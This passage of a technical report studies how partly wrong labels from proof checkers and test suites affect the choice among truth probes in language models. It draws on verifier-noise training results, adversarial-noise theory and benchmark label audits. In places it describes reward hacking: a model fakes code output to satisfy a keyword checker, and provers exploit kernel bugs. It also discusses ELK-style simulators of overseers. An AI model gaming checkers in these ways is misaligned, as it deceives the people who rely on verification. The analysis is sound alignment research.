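No published experiment seems to have used labels known to be partly wrong to choose among truth probes. The closest work on probes is *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), which trained probes on labels that marked some correct answers as incorrect. Correcting the labels lowered one miss rate from 79.7% to 77.9%, and the other reported figures changed less. This is weak evidence for the selection rule, because the experiment did not use the labels to choose between a truth probe and a rival.

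Researchers have done much more work on training language models with imperfect checkers. Usually, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This resembles a vote between kinds of answer, so random errors should have a similar effect.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same quantity in a mathematical model of this training. The push towards right answers is proportional to 1 − a − r, where a and r are the checker's false accept and false reject rates. If the quantity is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise affects only how long this takes. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, wrong answers replace right ones. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, accuracy rose when the quantity was positive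 and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed the test results for whole groups of answers with probability p. A reversed group moves the model in the opposite direction, so the average update is multiplied by 1 − 2p. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on simple Python problems stayed within one percentage point of the score with clean tests at noise rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% includes losses of up to 2.9 points, so the experiment does not establish a safe level of noise.

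Both results support the idea that a few random errors increase the amount of data needed but do not change which feature is chosen. However, training runs end long before the mathematical limit, and some models tolerate errors better than others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, includes one that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards, but a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the apparent tolerance for noise may partly be a property of those models.

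Errors do more harm when they follow a pattern. Cai and colleagues set the false accept rate at 20% and made the false reject rate depend on the answer's format, with 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Although 1 − a − r was always positive, training without correction lowered a small model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with either of their two corrections raised it, to 31.2% and 31.9% respectively.

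Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that random reversals are a poor model of real checkers, which give the same verdict every time. When they trained a model on reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes, accuracy was 8 to 10% lower than with clean data. Earlier work had reported much smaller losses from supposedly all-wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those answers were right. They also trained models to write database queries, using 600 human-labelled examples, 62% of which needed correction. Accuracy was 5 to 12% lower when the examples were left uncorrected.

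Persistent errors do not always do much damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with real test suites that were too weak. Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common in any of the three families it tested, which agrees with Rad and colleagues' prediction. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated on particular tasks.

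The worst results come from errors that a model can learn to cause. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the code's output, and according to Gupta and Joshi its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it to otherwise sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome, since training could collapse even when that rate was very low.

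The candidate truth features on a fixed list cannot change in response to the labels, as a model in training can. None of them can learn to exploit a fault in the checker, although one may already match the fault by chance.

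## Choosing a truth feature when label errors favour one candidate

A candidate that happens to match a checker's faults can fit the labels better than truth does, even when very few labels are wrong. Suppose that the truth feature and a rival disagree on 3% of questions, and that 2% of all labels are wrong. A random audit would find the labels 98% accurate, but whether that is accurate enough to identify the truth feature depends on where the wrong labels fall.

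### When a 2% error rate is too high

In a set of 1,000 labelled questions, the two candidates disagree on 30, and 20 labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, on average fewer than one falls among the 30, and the truth feature easily matches more labels than its rival. If all 20 fall among the 30, two-thirds of the deciding labels are wrong, and the rival matches 20 of them while the truth feature matches 10.

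As before, d is the share of questions on which the candidates disagree, and η is the label error rate on those questions. Right labels there count for truth and wrong ones for the rival, so truth's expected lead, as a share of all labels, is

d(1 − η) − dη = d(1 − 2η).

The rival ties with truth when η reaches one half, which requires wrong labels on d/2 of all the questions. If the overall label error rate is below d/2, there are too few wrong labels for a tie, so truth wins in a large sample wherever the errors fall. Above d/2, the rival can win. In the example, the threshold is 1.5%.

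| Wrong labels among the 30 | η | Labels matching truth | Labels matching the rival | Truth's lead, as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (errors spread evenly) | 2% | 29.4 | 0.6 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 17% | 25 | 5 | 2% |
| 15 | 50% | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 | 67% | 10 | 20 | −1% |

All four rows have the same overall error rate of 2%. In the last row, collecting more labels makes the wrong choice more likely. If two-thirds of the labels in a large pool of disagreement questions are wrong, a single label drawn from that pool favours the rival 67% of the time. The majority of nine labels favours it 86% of the time, the majority of 25 favours it 96% of the time, and the majority of 99 almost always favours it. With random errors at a rate of 10%, nine labels were enough to pick truth from five candidates.

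Fitting the labels too well can be a warning sign. The rival disagrees with only 10 of the 1,000 labels, while truth disagrees with 20. Angluin and Laird estimate the label error rate as the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates, which here would give 1% instead of 2%. If a separate audit finds that 2% of labels are wrong, any candidate that disagrees with fewer than 2% must be matching some of the errors. But telling 1% from 2% takes an audit of many hundreds of labels.

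For the rival to tie in this example, labels on disagreement questions have to be wrong 25 times as often as the average label. Difficulty alone is unlikely to produce such a concentration. In SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu flagged overly strict tests almost four times as often among unsolved tasks as in the whole benchmark. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model checker that rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Even there, the rate in the hardest quarter can't be more than four times the average. A fourfold concentration reverses the choice only if the overall error rate exceeds 12.5%. Some of the test suites and formal benchmarks may have error rates that high, but at 2%, the rival can tie only if its errors match the label errors more closely than a shared tendency to fail on hard questions would produce.

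### Errors chosen by an adversary

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved that if an adversary who knows the right answers chooses the errors in the training data, the rate of those errors must be below ε/(1 + ε) for a learner to keep its own error rate to ε. By their rough reading, 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% error in the data.

The proof shows how the adversary can make two rival rules look identical. Suppose that case u is a positive example under the first rule only, and case w under the second only. If the first rule is correct, a share ε of the genuine positive examples are u, and the adversary uses every error to present w as positive. If the second rule is correct, u and w swap roles. With an error rate of β, the genuine case makes up (1 − β)ε of the examples presented as positive, and the false one makes up β. These shares are equal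 when β = ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 3%, each case then makes up 2.9% of the examples presented as positive, whichever rule is correct. The adversary can do the same with the negatives, so a learner cannot tell the rules apart from any number of examples.

Learning also requires more examples as the error rate approaches the limit at which learning becomes impossible. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that when the error rate is below this limit by a margin Δ, the number of examples needed includes a term proportional to ε/Δ², so halving the margin quadruples that term.

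The limit of 2.9% is almost twice the 1.5% threshold in the example because the two adversaries have different powers. In Kearns and Li's model, chance decides which examples the adversary may replace, and most of these would have been ones on which the rules agree. Replacing one of those adds a vote for the rival without removing one from truth. An adversary who can pick which labels to reverse does both with every error, so it needs only half as many errors. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, call the first model malicious noise and the second nasty noise. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) introduced the second in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, and it more closely matches errors that concentrate on disagreement questions.

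*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) explains the d/2 threshold in terms of a coin toss. If two rules differ on 2% of cases, an adversary who may corrupt 1% of the labels can make the labels on those cases look like coin tosses, whichever rule is right. A learner who commits to one rule risks being wrong on the full 2%, while one who tosses a coin on those cases will be wrong on only 1% on average. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case expected error but does not identify the truth feature. Researchers who suspect that they are past the threshold could keep both candidates and treat the questions on which the two disagree as undecided.

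These results limit what anyone can guarantee but don't predict what will happen, because nobody arranges a checker's errors to mislead people who compare truth features. However, a rival feature that matches the errors for some ordinary reason has the same effect as an adversary.

### A feature that tracks acceptance

The extreme case is a feature that represents "the checker accepts this" instead of "this is true". It matches every label by definition and disagrees with truth exactly where the labels are wrong, so d equals the overall label error rate and η is 100%. The error rate is therefore above d/2 unless the checker is perfect. If 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the acceptance feature matches all 1,000 and truth matches 980. If a better checker gets only one label wrong, the acceptance feature still matches more labels, 1,000 to 999.

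If no label in the sample is wrong, the two candidates tie. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing", and the ally trials in the secret-bit game are an example. More labels from the same checker can only prolong the tie or break it in favour of acceptance.

Mistaking the acceptance feature for the truth feature does little harm on questions like the labelled ones, because the acceptance feature is wrong on only 2% of them. It could do much more harm on other questions. Nobody knows what value the feature would take for a claim about history, which has no formal proof to accept. If a prover learns to exploit a bug in the checker, the feature's value will be as high for the resulting invalid proofs as for valid ones.

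The research organisation ARC described a similar problem with people in place of the checker. In ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a model predicts what a camera will record and "knows" when somebody has tampered with the camera, even though a viewer can't see this. ARC wants to train the model to report such facts. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains the worry that a search for any translation of the model's knowledge that fits the data will find a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Labels from a proof checker could expose a human simulator on questions that people get wrong, but they can't expose a simulator of the proof checker, because its answers would match the labels even where the labels are wrong.

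It is unclear whether models contain an acceptance feature separate from truth. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) cites a finding that models' internal representations correlate strongly with whether a program passes its tests. Either feature would produce that correlation, since most programs that pass are correct. The paper also describes a dataset of 1,217 labelled pairs, whose creators had a language model insert an error into a correct program and then discarded every altered program that still passed the tests. The discarded programs include the only ones that could separate correctness from acceptance, which are wrong programs that pass. Comparing the two features would require keeping the discarded programs and checking that each inserted error really makes the program wrong.

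Training that rewards accepted answers may lead a model to represent acceptance, but the model may also represent truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually recovered the model's knowledge, regardless of its output. This makes truth more likely to be among the candidate features, but it doesn't make flawed labels more likely to select it.

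### Faults that could match a rival

Each fault in the seven cases would favour a different rival. Nobody has measured how likely each match is, so the table gives a judgement.

| Fault | Rival that would match the wrong labels | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Misformalised statement | The answer to the question as somebody might misread it | Plausible, more so if a similar model wrote the translation |
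| Weak tests | "This program works on ordinary inputs" | Plausible |
| Tests written for one particular fix | "This patch resembles the published fix" | Plausible if the model has memorised the fix |
| Failed proof search recorded as "false" | "This statement looks easy to prove" | Likely |
| Kernel bug | "The checker accepts this" | Low, unless a prover searches for accepted proofs |

A language model that translates a question into Lean may misread it in the same way as the model under study, especially if both come from the same family. The label then applies to the misread question, and a feature that tracks the same misreading will match it. Lean's conventions could have a similar effect in a model trained on a lot of Lean code. In the FormalMath problem about the sets M and N, a feature that treats 1 − 4 as 0 would match the wrong label.

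*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports that the wrong programs accepted by weak tests looked like honest attempts, and that models produced the same wrong outputs before any training on those tests. A feature in such a model that tracks whether a program looks right would probably rate these programs as correct, matching the tests' wrong labels.

Most kernel bugs are unrelated to what a model represents. If an honest proof accidentally triggered one, the wrong label would be as likely to fall on a question where the candidates agree as on any other. But a prover that searches for accepted proofs can use the bug to get false statements accepted. The resulting labels favour every rival to the truth feature that tends to answer "true" on hard questions.

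The experiments on sums by Egashira and colleagues also show that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Accuracy collapsed under some patterns in which the wrongly accepted answers lay unevenly around the correct one. The even pattern only stalled progress, although its error rate was strictly higher.

### Label errors and the ranking of classifiers

The best-documented case of models matching label errors comes from image recognition. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then paid online workers to check them. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 classifiers largely unchanged.

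Correcting the labels nearly reversed the classifiers' ranking on the mislabelled images. NASNet, a large classifier, fell from first to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. Part of this reversal is inevitable, because a classifier that gives the wrong label for an image can't also give the corrected one. Still, NASNet's original lead on those images came from matching the wrong labels.

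These images made up only 2.9% of the test set, too few to change the overall ranking. Northcutt and colleagues then removed correctly labelled images at random to raise that share. At about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, while ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones.

*BigO(Bench)* (2025) points out that this happens because the classifiers had learned from training data with the same kinds of errors. The model that contains a candidate truth feature may also have learned from the same checker's verdicts or a similar benchmark.

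Newer studies disagree about how often errors change a ranking. *BigO(Bench)* notes that a much larger test suite for HumanEval hardly changed the order of the models, except where they were nearly tied. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored 103 image models and found a correlation of 0.90 between the rankings before and after correction, where 1 means identical. However, a group of models that learn from images and text went from 3.7 points less robust than expected under the original labels to 2.1 points more robust under the corrected ones.

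Other corrections changed model rankings substantially. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, and 16 systems moved by an average of five places. One rose from 14th to fifth. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a benchmark for testing whether models can tell if an object is in a picture. The errors were unevenly distributed, and some of the best-scoring models dropped to the bottom after the correction.

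*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports the clearest example of a model that reproduces label errors. On items that the paper's method identified as mislabelled, one reward model (a model that scores answers) agreed with the wrong label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Scoring against the original labels would have counted those agreements as correct. The paper suggests that the model had seen the benchmark or had been tuned to it too closely.

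These results suggest that label errors seldom reverse a large lead between candidate truth features but can easily reverse a small one. Candidates on a short list may well agree with the labels about equally often, since any that often contradicted them would have been eliminated early.

### Lowering the error rate on disagreement questions

A remedy helps only if it lowers η on the questions where the candidates disagree. One option is to keep a label only when two unrelated checkers give the same result. If each is independently wrong on 20% of the disagreement questions, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%, so about 6% of the remaining labels are wrong. If the checkers share every fault, the error rate stays at 20%.

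Keeping only the labels on which two checkers agree can also raise the error rate, because it increases the share of whichever labels are already in the majority, right or wrong. If each checker is independently wrong on two-thirds of the questions where the candidate features disagree, both are wrong on 44% of those questions and both are right on 11%, so 80% of the remaining labels are wrong.

Unrelated checkers are also hard to find. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. A second kernel doesn't help if the statement is misformalised, but a second person translating the question separately could. The order of the checks also matters. Cai and colleagues pass answers that a rule-based checker has rejected to a language model for a second opinion. This can correct false rejects but not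 false accepts, so a rival that benefits from false accepts keeps its advantage.

Testing the negation works well against some faults. If a prover has found a proof of False, having it attempt both a statement and its negation reveals the fault, because it can prove both. For a vacuous theorem, the test is whether the prover can also prove the opposite conclusion from the same assumptions. Testing the theorem's full negation doesn't work, because proving it would require a case that meets the assumptions but not the conclusion, and no such case exists. Neither test detects a misformalised statement that is consistent but expresses a different problem from the one intended.

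For programs, the equivalent of a disproof is an input on which the program fails. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a language model examines a program, runs its own tests and may submit code that generates one such input. A separate judge checks that the input is legal and compares the program's output with that of a reference solution. A failure on a legal input proves the program wrong even if it passed the official tests, so the method can remove false accepts but does not correct false rejects.

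Researchers can also discard labels that depend on one fragile step, such as native evaluation, subtraction of natural numbers or an unvetted definition. Suppose 15 of 45 disagreement labels depend on such a step and 12 of those are wrong, while only 3 of the other 30 are. Discarding the 15 lowers η from 33% to 10%. By the formula for random errors, the number of labels needed to choose among five candidates at a 1% risk then falls from 108 to 19, so the remaining 30 are enough, although the original 45 were not. But if the candidates disagree only on questions that involve the fragile step, discarding those labels leaves none for choosing between them.

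Researchers can sometimes find the fragile steps in advance. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per task from an untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. The tasks with high counts were mostly the ones where training later rewarded wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). This method needs a better test suite for comparison, and researchers who have one should also use it for the labels.

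### An audit of 60 disagreement questions

Auditing the labels on questions where two candidates disagree can both measure the error rate that affects the choice between them and lower it. Suppose a checker has labelled 10,000 questions. Candidates A and B disagree on 300 of them, and the labels agree with B on 200 of those and with A on 100. The researchers don't know that A is the truth feature, so 200 of these labels are wrong. If all the other labels are right, the overall error rate is 2%.

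The researchers draw 60 of the 300 questions at random, and 40 of the labels match B. Two reviewers check whether each formal statement or test suite matches its question, without seeing the candidates' answers. When they find a fault, they repair it and run the checker again.

Suppose they find the faults behind 28 of the 40 wrong labels and mistakenly flag two of the 20 correct ones. Rerunning the checker reverses the 28 wrong labels and leaves the two correct ones unchanged.

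| | Labels matching A | Labels matching B | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| After the audit | 48 | 12 | 20% |

Even if the reviewers corrected only 11 of the 40 wrong labels, A would be ahead, although by a margin too small to trust.

If each reviewer spends an hour per question and each of the 30 repairs takes three hours, the audit takes 210 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $21,000 plus computing costs. These rates are guesses, and a research problem could take far longer. For comparison, the experts who checked ImageNet labels for Northcutt and colleagues averaged 67 seconds per image. Reviewers sampling from all 10,000 questions would have to read about 2,000 to find 60 disagreement questions, which would take 4,000 hours.

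The reviewers must not know which candidate a label favours, because people look harder for faults in results they dislike. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in a checker for programming tasks, and in all but one case the researchers had first blamed the model. Twenty-four of the defects were false rejects and two were false accepts, perhaps partly because people are more likely to investigate a rejection.

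Reviewing only the labels that favour one candidate can reverse a correct choice. Suppose that B is the truth feature and rightly leads A by 200 labels to 100, but 60% of the formal statements contain a slip that doesn't change the checker's verdict. Researchers who hope for A, and who discard every label favouring B whose statement contains a slip, would remove 120 labels and leave A ahead by 100 to 80. Repairing the statements and running the checker again is safer, because it keeps the labels that were correct despite the slip.

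In the example, the audit leaves 12 wrong labels in place. Reviewers cannot see some faults, such as an unknown kernel bug, by reading the statement, and they may misread a question in the same way as the translator. Replacing the reviewers with language models would be cheaper but would not remove the problem, since the automated judges in *Hard or Mislabeled?* missed about a third of the wrong labels that a person found. Careful people also differ. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found slight inconsistencies between its own corrections of 100 mathematics questions and another team's.

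The audit also misses label errors on questions where A and B agree, and those errors affect how much to trust the winner. Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine ImageNet pictures that their program had not flagged, and 16% of those had label errors too. This raised their estimate of the error rate for the whole set from 6% to nearly 20%. In the audit described in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), reviewers corrected 211 of the 363 items that a panel of models had flagged, but nobody checked a random sample of the rest, so the number of remaining errors is unknown.

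If the candidates include an acceptance feature, every label on which it differs from truth is wrong. Reviewers then have to correct more than half of those labels, not just a quarter, before truth matches the labels better than acceptance does. They can do this when the errors come from misformalised statements and weak tests. If most of the wrong labels come from a fault that neither the checker nor the reviewers can detect, the acceptance feature remains the better match.
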